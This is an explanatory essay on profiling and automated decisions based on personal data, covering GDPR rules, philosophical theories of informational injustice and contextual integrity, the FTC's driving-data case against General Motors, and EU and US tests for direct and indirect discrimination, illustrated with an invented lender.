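# Informational justice and non-discrimination in profiling and decisions based on personal data

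## How personal data become a profile and then a decision

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Banks use it to estimate whether applicants will repay loans, insurers to set premiums based on how customers drive, and tax offices to select returns for inspection. The result often feeds into a decision, such as whether the bank grants the loan. Ethical and legal debate about such decisions concerns both the information used to make them and how they treat people compared with one another.

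In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, listed speed, savings and fewer unpaid bills among the reasons organisations use profiling and automated decisions. It added that automation may make decisions more consistent by leaving less room for human error, discrimination and abuse of power. It also warned that people may not know they are being profiled, and that a profile can repeat old stereotypes or deny someone a service without good reason. Philosophers also worry about where the data came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* includes "informational injustice" among the moral reasons for protecting personal data. Jeroen van den Hoven uses this term for moving data between social spheres, such as medicine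 and commerce, in a way that disrespects the boundary between them.

Writers divide the process differently. The Article 29 Working Party took a three-stage account from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU: someone collects data, software looks for correlations in them, and someone applies a correlation to an individual. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a doctoral thesis on online advertising, distinguished five phases: collection, storage, analysis, disclosure and the use of the data for targeted advertisements. Disclosure deserves its own phase because the firm that collects data is often not the firm that acts on them. A loan decision adds two steps. A cut-off or an official turns a score into an outcome, and the outcome is added to the records as new data.

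### The data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines personal data as information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as a delivery address. The word "identifiable" makes the definition broad. A name is enough to identify someone, but a customer number, location data, an online identifier or a combination of facts about the person's economic or social position may also be enough.

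The breadth of the legal definition of personal data matters because much profiling is done without knowing the person's name. Zuiderveen Borgesius gave the example of a person who often visits websites about cars and soccer, and whom an advertising firm might profile as a male sports enthusiast. When the same person books a flight to Amsterdam, they may see an advertisement for tickets to a game of the local club, Ajax. Nobody involved has to know who the person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with a distinction from the philosophy of language between using a description to refer to a particular person the speaker has in mind and using it to refer to whoever fits it. If the legal definition covered only the first use, much of the data that an organisation could later apply to someone would have no protection.

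In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The governments of the member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day White reported, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they had kept the existing wide definition, which remained the law, and that talks between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament had settled its position.

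How does an organisation come to hold such data? Take a woman who applies for a loan through an app.

- She gives some data herself, such as her income and rent.
- The lender observes others, for instance the location of her phone.
- It can buy more from a data broker, a firm that compiles information from public and private sources and sells it.
- It can infer the rest: from her bank transactions it may conclude that she is about to change jobs.

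An inference of this kind is new personal data that the person it describes never provided. A credit score is probably the most familiar example. Data brokers often sell inferences too. The Article 29 Working Party cited a US Senate committee's 2013 staff report on brokers that sorted consumers into categories with titles such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Tough Start: Young Single Parents". Financial companies bought these profiles and offered the people in them payday loans and other high-cost credit.

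Sensitive data, which European law calls "special categories", get stricter protection than other personal data. A record of a prescription is an everyday example. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, a provision of the GDPR, covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. It prohibits processing these data, with ten exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care, and information that the person has manifestly made public. Income, debts and postcode are not on the list. The prohibition may be loosened, as White reported that the member states' position of October 2026 would allow the use of sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models,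 under new safeguards.

Data can become sensitive after an organisation has collected them. A record of someone's food shopping is not health data in itself, but it may reveal their state of health when combined with information on the quality and energy content of the food. The Article 29 Working Party held that the stricter rules for sensitive data then apply to the result. A lender who buys supermarket records may therefore end up with health data that neither the shop nor the customer recorded.

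### The model and the score

To get from data to a prediction, the lender next takes earlier loans for which it knows both the borrower's recorded features and whether the borrower repaid. Software fits a model to these cases by adjusting the weight of each feature (income, length of employment, missed bills and so on) until the predictions for past borrowers match the actual outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, here an estimated probability of default. This score serves the same purpose as the total on an old-fashioned scorecard, which a clerk could add up by hand, although a modern model may combine thousands of features in ways that no clerk could follow.

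Scoring an applicant in this way is profiling. So is a car insurer's use of sensors to detect fast acceleration and sudden braking and rate the driver accordingly. The Article 29 Working Party divided the GDPR's definition of profiling into three elements: the processing is at least partly automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Because of the third element, a shop that sorts its customers by age to get an overview of its clientele is not profiling them unless it uses the age bracket to draw a conclusion about a particular customer.

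The model can score people whose data were not used to build it. Suppose the applicant has just arrived from abroad and has never borrowed anything. The lender can still score her because the model relies on what happened to others "who appear statistically similar", in the Article 29 Working Party's phrase. The lender is applying a group profile, which is a pattern found in one set of people and used on anyone who matches it.

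This limits what control over one's own data can achieve. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she can have it corrected, and her score will change. But the prediction may still be wrong about her when every entry is right, and then she has nothing to correct. She also has no say over the records of earlier borrowers, from which the lender learned how people with incomes like hers tend to repay. Similarly, an earlier borrower who agreed to the use of their repayment history has helped determine how the lender will treat strangers.

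### The outcome

A score leads to a decision only when someone attaches a consequence to it, often by setting a threshold. Suppose a lender earns €100 on each loan that is repaid and loses €900 on each default. If a share *p* of similar borrowers default, the expected return per loan is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*. The lender makes money only if *p* is below 0.1, so it refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. A lender that can recover more after a default will set a higher cut-off and accept more people, even with the same model and scores. A benefits office with enough staff for 500 checks a month may check the people with the 500 highest scores. In each case the threshold depends on costs, capacity or policy rather than on facts about the person scored.

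An official may instead look at the score and decide. The Article 29 Working Party illustrated the difference with an online loan application. In one version, a human uses an automatically produced profile to decide whether to grant the loan. In the other, an algorithm decides, and no human meaningfully assesses the decision before the applicant receives it. Only the second is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, a provision of the GDPR, places special limits on such decisions where they have legal or similarly significant effects.

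A speeding fine based on a camera image alone is an automated decision, but it involves no profiling because the camera system predicts nothing about the driver. It would involve profiling if the amount of the fine depended on the driver's habits over time. Profiling can also take place without an automated decision, as when a bank profiles a mortgage applicant but an employee makes the decision.

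In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO, the UK regulator, made the employee's judgement the test of whether a decision is solely automated. A process may still be solely automated if a human only types in the data, but not if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it to the individual. This test leaves unclear how to classify a decision by an official who looks at every score but almost never departs from one. Under the current UK provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. That requirement is relevant to the official's case but does not settle it.

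The lender then adds approved borrowers' repayment histories to the data it will use to fit the next model. Refused applicants produce no such history, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. The lender can therefore use mistaken approvals, which show up as defaults, to correct the model, but not mistaken refusals. A refusal may still have effects elsewhere, for instance if the applicant has to turn to a more expensive lender and falls behind there.

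### Where data protection and non-discrimination law begin to apply

Data protection law applies from the moment personal data are collected, because the GDPR counts collection as "processing". The obligations continue through analysis to the use of the profile. They also apply when the data pass from one organisation to another. The Article 29 Working Party took the view that people can exercise their rights against both the company that created a profile and the company that used it to make a decision.

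Non-discrimination law mainly begins to apply at the point of treatment, when someone refuses a person, charges her more or offers her worse terms. It is organised around protected grounds, which are traits such as sex, ethnicity or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Treating someone worse because of such a trait is direct discrimination. For example, a landlord discriminates directly if he turns a tenant away because of her ethnicity, even if he uses no database. The law also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

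Protected grounds and sensitive data overlap only partly. Ethnicity and religion belong to both groups. Sex and age are protected grounds in EU law but not special categories under *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*.

Data protection law and non-discrimination law start to apply at different stages, so an organisation can comply with one and breach the other. A broker who secretly compiles profiles may violate data protection law before anyone has lost a loan over them, while a bank may discriminate using data it collected lawfully. After collecting data and before deciding on applicants, a lender fits its model, choosing which past cases and features to use. Data protection law covers this work insofar as it uses personal data. Non-discrimination law usually does not apply until a score affects somebody, even though these choices largely determine who will be refused.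 The two bodies of law still overlap, since the Article 29 Working Party also treated discriminatory denial of jobs, credit or insurance as a possible breach of the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair.

### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender has 5,000 applicants from group A and 5,000 from group B, an ethnic minority. A model sorts them into low-risk and high-risk bands, and the lender approves only those in the low-risk band.

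| Group | Risk band | Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | Low | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 5% | Approve |
| A | High | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% | Refuse |
| B | Low | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | Approve |
| B | High | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 30% | Refuse |

The lender approves 4,000 applicants from group A (80%) and 2,000 from group B (40%). Within each risk band, the default rate is the same for both groups. The overall default rate is 10% for A's applicants and 20% for B's, because a larger share of B's applicants fall in the high-risk band.

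A real lender would not have all the information in the table. It would see the 300 defaults among the 6,000 people it approved, but not that 2,800 of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. The table also does not show which data the lender used to sort people into bands. It may have used income and past repayments, postcodes, or records of grocery purchases bought from a broker. Which of these data may count in a decision about a person? Once they count, what does equal treatment of the applicants in A and B require?

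## Using data outside the setting in which they were given

Suppose the invented lender buys pharmacy records from a data broker and puts an applicant in the high-risk band because she takes an antidepressant. She told a doctor about her symptoms to get treatment, and the lender is now using that information to refuse her a loan. Even an applicant who would have defaulted could object to this use of her prescriptions. Van den Hoven (2009) argues in *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data* that complaints like this are often called privacy complaints when they are really about justice.

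### Four reasons for protecting personal data

Philosophers broadly agree that privacy matters but have never agreed on a definition. Van den Hoven compared their search to the attempts to define knowledge, which went on for decades without producing an accepted answer. Few urgent decisions depend on the definition of knowledge, but hospitals, legislators and software engineers have to decide now who may see which data. The concept of privacy also leads into an old dispute between liberals, who stress the individual's right to some space, and communitarians, who worry that anonymity shelters free riders. He therefore asked why anyone should protect personal data, just as one might ask why people protect nuclear reactors, medieval manuscripts, babies and bird sanctuaries. There are good grounds for limiting access to each, but the grounds differ, and so does the right form of protection.

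Van den Hoven gave four reasons for protecting personal data. The most obvious is to prevent harm. Thieves use personal data to empty bank accounts, and stalkers use them to find their victims. When the Nazis occupied the Netherlands, they used a well-organised but badly protected population register to find and deport Jews. Van den Hoven remarked that it would be strange to call this a violation of their privacy, because the harm was far worse.

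Another reason is informational inequality. Someone who buys a coffee may also be selling the record of the purchase, often without knowing what it is worth or how it will be used. Rules on transparency and contract terms can make that market fairer. A further reason is moral autonomy. People want to present themselves as they see fit, and to change, without others fixing their identity for them. Van den Hoven drew here on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that we owe each person an effort to see the world from their point of view, which a label such as "junior executive" leaves out.

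The remaining reason is informational injustice, the wrongful transfer of data between spheres. (Organisational psychologists use "informational justice" to mean the quality of the explanation people get for a decision.) Van den Hoven thought that liberals and communitarians could both accept the reasons based on harm, inequality and injustice, whereas the appeal to autonomy requires a liberal view of the self.

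More than one reason may apply to the same loan. If the broker's files leak and a thief borrows money in the applicant's name, she suffers harm, and the remedy is better security. If the pharmacy got her agreement through terms she could not have understood, the remedy is a fairer contract. Neither remedy addresses the complaint that her prescriptions should play no part in the loan decision.

### Walzer's spheres

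That complaint draws on the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Spheres of Justice* appeared in 1983. Walzer rejected the search for a single principle for distributing everything. Reiner (2025) explains in *Walzer and Justice* that, for Walzer, the members of a society create goods together and give them shared meanings, and a good's meaning provides the reasons people should get it. Medical care should go to those who need it, political office to those who win elections, and money to those who acquire it in free exchange. Some people will then be richer or more powerful than others, which Walzer did not consider unjust in itself.

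Walzer opposed dominance. A good is dominant when having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. Money is dominant in a society where it buys votes, degrees and quicker treatment. Sharing the money out equally would not help for long, since people would use it differently and end up unequal again. Walzer proposed instead to limit what money can buy through "blocked exchanges", such as a ban on selling votes. If the boundaries between spheres hold, the result is what he called complex equality, in which people are unequal within each sphere but their position in one does not decide their position in the others.

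Complex equality also assumes that the same people will not win in every sphere. If they did, separate distributions would still add up to a hierarchy. Reiner reports Walzer's "democratic wager" that human talents are too varied for this to happen. Widely shared data make the wager riskier. If lenders, landlords and insurers all consult the same record, someone who misses payments for a year after a divorce may do badly with each of them for much longer, although she had trouble in only one part of her life.

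### The argument about information, tested on cases

Walzer's book does not discuss information technology or privacy, as Nagenborg, in *Designing Spheres of Informational Justice*, points out. Van den Hoven made the extension, and his argument comes down to four premises:

1. Goods have social meanings, and these fix how people should distribute them.
2. Information about people has a local meaning too, which fixes who should have access to it and for what.
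3. Anyone who uses information from one sphere to allocate a good in another lets a person's standing in the one settle their standing in the other.
4. It is unjust to settle someone's standing in this way.

If all four are true, such transfers are unjust.

Medical data used to refuse a mortgage, one of van den Hoven's own examples, looks like the clearest case. Patients generally accept the use of their records to treat them or their relatives, and even for research that benefits strangers, but they object when the records are used to deny them a home. The lender can defend the refusal under Walzer's rule, which forbids distributing a good because of what someone has or lacks elsewhere "without regard to the meaning" of that good. A mortgage is a commitment to repay over decades, and a serious illness may end the income that repays it, so a lender that considers illness for this reason is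 taking the meaning of a mortgage into account.

So the meaning of a mortgage may not rule out health as a consideration. Health information might instead be ruled out because it came from a consultation where the patient spoke freely, expecting only medical staff to hear. This objection to the source of the data is separate from an objection to the ground of the decision, and either can apply without the other. If the lender asks about illness on its own form, no data have left the clinic, yet her health still determines whether she can buy a home. If the lender buys her pharmacy records and never uses them, the data have left their sphere, but her standing has not changed.

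It is also doubtful that mortgages have one social meaning. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the general problem in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. Americans disagree about how much medical care the state owes the poor, and Dworkin took this disagreement as proof that they have no shared meaning to consult. Walzer had already answered that where understandings are controversial, justice requires a society to be faithful to the disagreement and provide institutions for expressing and settling it. Dworkin found this mysterious, since a society that has to choose one policy cannot be faithful to both sides. He also thought that justice must be "our critic not our mirror", or nobody could call an established convention unjust. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly found that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and gave no clear method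 for resolving conflicts.

Walzer's defenders can answer the point about criticism. In Reiner's account, the social critic argues that current practice does not live up to what fellow citizens already believe. The point about disagreement is harder to answer. *The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) offers one response, which is to let citizens decide the boundaries between spheres, with complex equality as their aim, instead of relying on meanings alone. This approach works better for mortgages. Even if people never agree on whether a home loan is an ordinary commercial product or the way to a necessity, they can still ask whether lenders' use of medical records, added to the other effects of illness, would leave the sick worse off in every sphere at once.

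The claim that information has a local meaning is easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that information from one sphere may change meaning when used in another. A doctor reads "sleeps badly" as a symptom, while an employer may read it as a forecast of sick leave. The data are accurate in both settings, but the doctor and the employer use them to answer different questions.

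Van den Hoven went further and argued that people would object to a transfer even when it benefits them. His example is a librarian who recommends a book on low-fat meals after learning a reader's cholesterol values from the medical record. Many readers would be taken aback, but it is less clear that they would have suffered an injustice in Walzer's sense. The librarian has not allocated anything on the basis of the reader's health, since the book was available to anyone, and the reader's standing in the library has not changed. The case therefore supports the premise about local meaning but not the premise about standing. If the librarian has wronged the reader, the wrong seems closer to van den Hoven's fourth reason, since the reader had not chosen to appear in the library as someone with a heart risk.

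Van den Hoven described social security agencies that outsource part of their operations to commercial banks. The bank uses software barriers to separate the staff and systems that handle benefits from its commercial branches. Claimants' data have moved to a bank, but if the barrier holds, nobody uses them to sell or refuse loans. The use of the data and the role of the person using them therefore matter more than which organisation holds them. By the same reasoning, a bank without such a barrier could commit an informational injustice without sending any records outside the bank. Even with a barrier, the bank controls it, and its commercial branch could profit from a breach.

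The use of rent payments in credit decisions casts doubt on the conclusion. A tenant who has never borrowed has no credit history, and lenders may refuse her for that reason alone. If her landlord reports ten years of punctual rent to a credit bureau, she may get the loan. Her standing as a tenant has then helped determine her standing as a borrower, which is wrong under the fourth premise. Yet she has hardly been treated unjustly, particularly if she asked for the report. A defender could say that renting and borrowing belong to the same commercial sphere, or that her consent changed what the information was for. Either reply would work, but a defender who gives one concedes that moving data from one setting to another is not enough to make the transfer wrong.

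Rent reporting can harm some tenants. A tenant who withholds rent because the landlord will not repair the heating could get a bad credit record from a housing dispute. And once most punctual tenants have volunteered their records, lenders may start to treat a missing record as a bad sign, which would make it harder for tenants who stay out to borrow. The fourth premise is more plausible as a presumption than as a rule. Anyone who moves data from one sphere to another owes the people affected a justification, and a stronger one if the transfer turns one disadvantage into several.

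The use of data can also be unjust when the data stay within their sphere. Suppose a hospital picks patients for extra care by how much it spent on them in the past. If patients from group B received less treatment than equally ill patients from group A, their past costs are lower, and the hospital will rank them as less in need. Walzer's theory still gives grounds to criticise the hospital, because it is not distributing care according to need. But the idea of informational injustice does not help here, since medical staff used medical data for a medical purpose.

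### Contextual integrity and the problem of boundaries

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, developed a related theory, contextual integrity, from 2004 onwards. Like van den Hoven, she drew on Walzer, but she offered her theory as an account of privacy, a notion he wanted to put aside. According to this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the context it came from. Describing a flow requires specifying five parameters, which the table does for the same prescription sent to a pharmacist and to a lender.

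| Parameter | Doctor to pharmacist | Pharmacy to lender |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | Her doctor | The pharmacy, through a broker |
| Recipient | The pharmacist | The lender |
| Type of information | A prescription | A prescription |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | By sale |

Nissenbaum distinguished two kinds of norm, and breaching either violates contextual integrity. Norms of appropriateness concern what information is fitting in a context. For example, a lender may ask for an applicant's income, but perhaps not her medical diagnoses. Norms of distribution concern where the information may go next, so the lender should not tell her landlord what she earns.

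Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, explains how Nissenbaum applied contextual integrity to new practices. An evaluator first compares the new flow of information with the established norms. A departure from them counts as a violation on the face of it, but the evaluator then asks whether the new flow still serves the values of the context, which in medicine include curing illness and relieving suffering. A hospital's new way of sharing scans might pass this second test, but selling prescription records to lenders probably would not.

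Contextual integrity explains the librarian's case better than informational injustice does, because it does not require that anyone gain or lose a good. For the same reason, it is less useful in the refused applicant's case. It explains why her prescription should not have reached the lender, but it is less helpful for judging the lender that put the question on its own form, since applicants are used to giving lenders information about themselves.

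Van den Hoven objected that Nissenbaum gave no account of the boundaries between contexts. Boundaries are disputed, fuzzy and always shifting, and he considered the idea of separate contexts "practically empty" without a theory of them. With Vincent Wiegel and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, he proposed defining a boundary as a list of statements about what each role may, may not or must do with each type of data. For example, a hospital janitor may not print patient records, and a nurse may not change laboratory results. Engineers can build such a list into software as a matrix of permissions.

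At the invented lender, the matrix might let staff who assess applications see income and past repayments but no health data. Staff who handle arrears could see a note about an illness if the borrower had volunteered it when asking for a pause in payments. Such rules are far more precise than an appeal to "the medical sphere", and people who disagree about privacy in general may well agree on them. But the matrix only records where someone has drawn a boundary and doesn't explain why it belongs there. Van den Hoven accepted that one has to argue for the constraints case by case, so he too lacks a general theory of boundaries, although his matrix is a better way to record the results.

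A related difficulty, which Nagenborg regards as the crucial one, is how many spheres there are and how to close them off from each other. For example, Van den Hoven suggested that people may not mind if commercial sites exchange information, but would mind if commercial sites used information from government sites. If "commercial" is a single sphere, an online pharmacy can sell its records to an online lender without the data leaving that sphere. To condemn the sale, one has to count the pharmacy as part of medicine, and it seems that one classifies it that way after already objecting to the sale.

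Nagenborg also asked whether privacy in Walzer's scheme is a social good, something attached to other social goods, or a human right. The answer matters because a community can revise the meaning of a social good, and might come to think of medical confidentiality as a luxury, whereas a human right would limit such revisions. Nagenborg left the question open, but thought the idea of spheres worth keeping because it is useful in designing information systems.

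Prégent's criticism concerns cases where the norms are missing. To judge how search engines treat people's queries, Nissenbaum compared the web to a library and concluded that searches deserve the confidentiality that librarians give to borrowing records. But a newspaper, a television channel or the Yellow Pages is also a public store of knowledge, and none of these has a norm of confidentiality. Even within the library, someone has to decide which norm prevails. The librarians' code calls for confidentiality, while the USA Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, allowed the government access. An evaluator who wants a certain answer can choose the comparison that gives it. Prégent concluded that the theory can judge technologies that overturn existing norms only after new norms have formed.

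Prégent argues that the second step, which looks at values, cannot be relied on to catch what the comparison misses, because a practice reaches this step only if the comparison has flagged it. People also disagree about the values, such as whether American health care exists to relieve suffering or to bring treatments efficiently to market. Nissenbaum has conceded that it is sometimes impossible to find the relevant norms, but replies that rival theories of privacy are no better off in such cases. The reply is fair, but it does not give the evaluator an answer. For loans, the problem is limited because medicine has old and firm norms of confidentiality, which make the sale of prescriptions easy to flag. Prégent's objection matters more for data from settings that hardly existed twenty years ago, such as phone apps and internet-connected cars.

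Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argued that if courts adopted the theory, judges would have to decide what the context is and weigh a long list of values, and that this uncertainty would favour the side with more money and better lawyers. A search engine could turn the library comparison around and claim the right to ask users for identification, because libraries ask for it before they lend books. Companies could also change their practices so slowly that nobody notices a breach, and courts would then judge the next change against the new norm.

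The point about slow change is the most serious, and it applies equally to Walzer and van den Hoven. If everyone came to expect lenders to read shopping records, the records would lose the local meaning on which the complaint depends. Diamantis did not claim that any other theory would do better, and suggested repairs, including an outright ban on certain practices even if people get used to them. *CA-CI*, by Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, similarly adds thresholds of human dignity to contextual integrity. Such thresholds would stop protection from weakening as expectations change, but they rely on a standard that does not come from the context.

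### Purpose limitation in European law

European law restricts the use of personal data by purpose instead of by sphere. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Van den Hoven thought older versions of this rule expressed the same idea as Walzer's blocked exchanges, because they keep information within the area for which the person gave consent.

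Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must consider, among other things, when it wants to use data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law to rely on. Take a supermarket that plans to sell its loyalty-card records to the invented lender:

- The link between the purposes is weak, since discounts on groceries have little to do with creditworthiness.
- The context of collection was a relationship between a shop and its customers, who would not expect a lender to be involved.
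- The nature of the data counts against the sale, because food purchases may reveal a person's state of health.
- The possible consequences include the refusal of a loan.
- Safeguards such as encryption or pseudonyms would not help much, because the lender needs to know whose records they are.

The sale would very likely fail the test. Most of these factors resemble the considerations in the philosophical debate, and the second is close to Nissenbaum's idea of context. The test also covers purpose, which the five parameters leave out. Two flows may have the same sender, recipient and type of data but serve different purposes, so Roemmich and colleagues add purpose as a separate parameter.

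However, the rule does not prohibit using data across spheres. The organisation that collects the data defines the purpose, so a supermarket that lists credit assessment among its purposes from the start has no change of purpose to justify, although it still needs a legal basis and has to inform its customers. The compatibility test does not apply when people consent to the new use, and many people consent to terms they have not read. It also does not apply when a law that meets certain conditions allows the new use, so a legislature can let tax inspectors, for example, use data from another sphere. One purpose can also span several spheres, since a bank, an insurer and a benefits office may all give fraud prevention as their purpose.

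Purpose limitation is also mainly a rule about the source of data. A lender that asks applicants about their health, and declares that it will use the answers to assess the loan, has not changed the purpose of the data. Other provisions may stop it, in particular the stricter rules for sensitive data. But where the data are not sensitive, purpose limitation does not determine which facts are fitting grounds for refusing someone a loan.

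### Driving data sold on to insurers

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting drivers' precise locations from their cars, sometimes every three seconds, and records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. According to the complaint, the company used a misleading process to sign customers up for Smart Driver, a feature it presented as a way to assess their own driving, and then sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set premiums or deny cover. General Motors had ended the programme in 2024, after press reports about it. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

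The order the FTC finalised in January 2026 bars General Motors from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For the order's full twenty-year term, the company must generally get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars. Drivers can also request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion.

The case for calling this an informational injustice rests on how the insurers got the data. Drivers who thought they were getting feedback on their driving were also supplying evidence to insurers, and had no chance to refuse or to drive with that in mind. Basing insurance decisions on driving data is hard to fault in principle, because the way people drive affects how likely they are to crash. Some insurers openly offer policies with a tracking device, and a driver who chooses one has little reason to complain when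 hard braking raises the premium. Late-night driving is harder to judge. It may predict accidents, but a nurse on night shifts drives late because of her job, so her position in one sphere affects what she pays in another.

The FTC relied on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices rather than on an argument of this kind, and its complaint centred on what drivers knew and had agreed to. For five years, however, the ban works like one of Walzer's blocked exchanges, since General Motors cannot send the data to the agencies even if the driver is willing. After that, the driver's consent is enough. This should satisfy someone who objects only to the deception, but someone who thinks that cars should not send insurers data about their drivers at all will regard the later consent as a formality.

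### When the company crosses the boundary

Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, apply Walzer to technology companies that enter medicine or education, more than to data that leave them. They argue that digital products and expertise have become a dominant good. In their account, large technology firms earned much of their lead in the "digital sphere", and this lead now gives them influence over hospitals, schools and public administration, where they lack both the relevant expertise and the accountability of a public body.

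Their main example is the contact-tracing system that Google and Apple built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its design protected users' privacy well, but the system also gave the two companies a role in public health policy that nobody had assigned to them. Compliance with data protection law did not prevent this, and Stevens and colleagues argue that a focus on compliance may even make such expansion easier. The risks they list include a poor return for the public sector, dependence on a few suppliers, and the gradual reshaping of a field to suit the firms' interests. They add that hospitals, schools and governments often invite the companies in because they want digital solutions to real shortages.

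It is debatable whether a digital sphere exists as medicine does, with its own good and a principle for distributing it. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge this doubt but defend the idea as a useful device. The argument about influence does not depend on it, because Walzer's objection to dominance applies wherever a company turns success in one field into power over another. Such power may matter to a person facing a decision even when no record has been transferred. For example, a supplier that designs the software a hospital uses to rank patients has some say in what counts as need, although it may never see a patient's name.

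"Data justice" is a broader notion still. Lina Dencik and colleagues used the term in 2016 to connect debates about surveillance with campaigns for social justice. Linnet Taylor defined it in 2017 as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the digital data they produce. Data justice therefore covers discrimination, access to technology and the power to refuse it, whether or not data have crossed from one sphere to another. It also covers people about whom too few data exist, such as the tenant without a credit history. In her case, data justice may support the same transfer that informational injustice counts against.

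## What makes discrimination wrong, and how the law tests for it

The invented lender may approve 80% of group A and only 40% of group B even if it uses only income, past repayments and length of employment, all of which applicants supplied for this purpose. A court would not infer discrimination from these approval rates alone. It would ask a series of questions that depend on whether the claim is of direct or indirect discrimination.

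### The test for direct discrimination

Under the EU's equality directives, a lender discriminates directly if, on a protected ground, it treats one person less favourably than it treats, has treated or would treat another in a comparable situation. The test therefore requires a comparison, a disadvantage and a causal link between the disadvantage and the protected ground.

A refused applicant from B must compare herself with a real or hypothetical applicant from A who resembles her in everything relevant to the loan. In the lending example, her claim fails on this comparison because the lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band, whatever their group. It would succeed if the lender required a better score from B's applicants than from A's.

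The choice of comparator can decide a case. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who rejects a suitable woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on the ground of sex, even if no man applied for the job. Treating unlike cases alike may also be discriminatory. *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason* (2021), a foreword in a data protection journal, gives the example of pandemic relief for self-employed people based on their average profits over the previous three years. A woman who earned less because she was pregnant gets the same relief as someone who simply had a poor year.

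The disadvantage may be a refusal, a higher interest rate or a longer wait. Direct discrimination does not require hostility, so a landlord who turns minority tenants away only because the neighbours would complain still commits it. The foreword defines discrimination more narrowly, as deliberate exclusion out of disrespect or lack of concern, but EU law has no such condition.

Once a claimant has shown direct discrimination, EU law allows few defences. A lender that demanded a better score from group B than from group A could not justify this by pointing out that B's applicants default twice as often.

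In US law, disparate treatment requires intent to treat people differently because of a protected trait, but not ill will. The stricter cut-off for B would therefore be unlawful there too. US and European law differ when a trait influences a decision unintentionally, for instance through a loan officer's unconscious bias. A European court can find discrimination because the trait caused the refusal, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to prove intent.

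### The test for indirect discrimination

The idea of indirect discrimination owes much to an American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passes in two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that either was closely related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, regardless of what the company had intended.

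A claimant today starts with a rule that applies to everyone and compares its effects on different groups. The hypothetical lender refuses all high-risk applicants, which excludes 60% of group B and 20% of group A. Lawyers and statisticians disagree about how to measure such a gap and how large it must be, but this one is large by any usual standard.

The rule must also cause the gap, though the claimant may not have to explain how. In *Essop* (2017), older and ethnic minority candidates failed a civil service test more often than others, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to identify those reasons. This matters for complex models, whose users may know that a group does badly without knowing why. US law is stricter in one respect, because a plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity.

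The lender must then show that its rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate way to achieve it. Avoiding losses is a legitimate aim. If the lender earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €900 on each default, as assumed earlier, an average loan in the high-risk band would lose €200. Lending to all 4,000 refused applicants would cost the lender €800,000, more than the €300,000 it makes on the 6,000 it approves.

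The lender will find it harder to show that the rule is necessary, since 2,100 of the 3,000 applicants it refuses from B would have repaid. Suppose rent records would let it identify 1,000 of those 3,000 whose default rate is only 5%. By approving them, the lender would raise its approval rate for B from 40% to 60% and earn another €50,000, less the cost of the records. It would then have little basis for claiming that its present rule is necessary.

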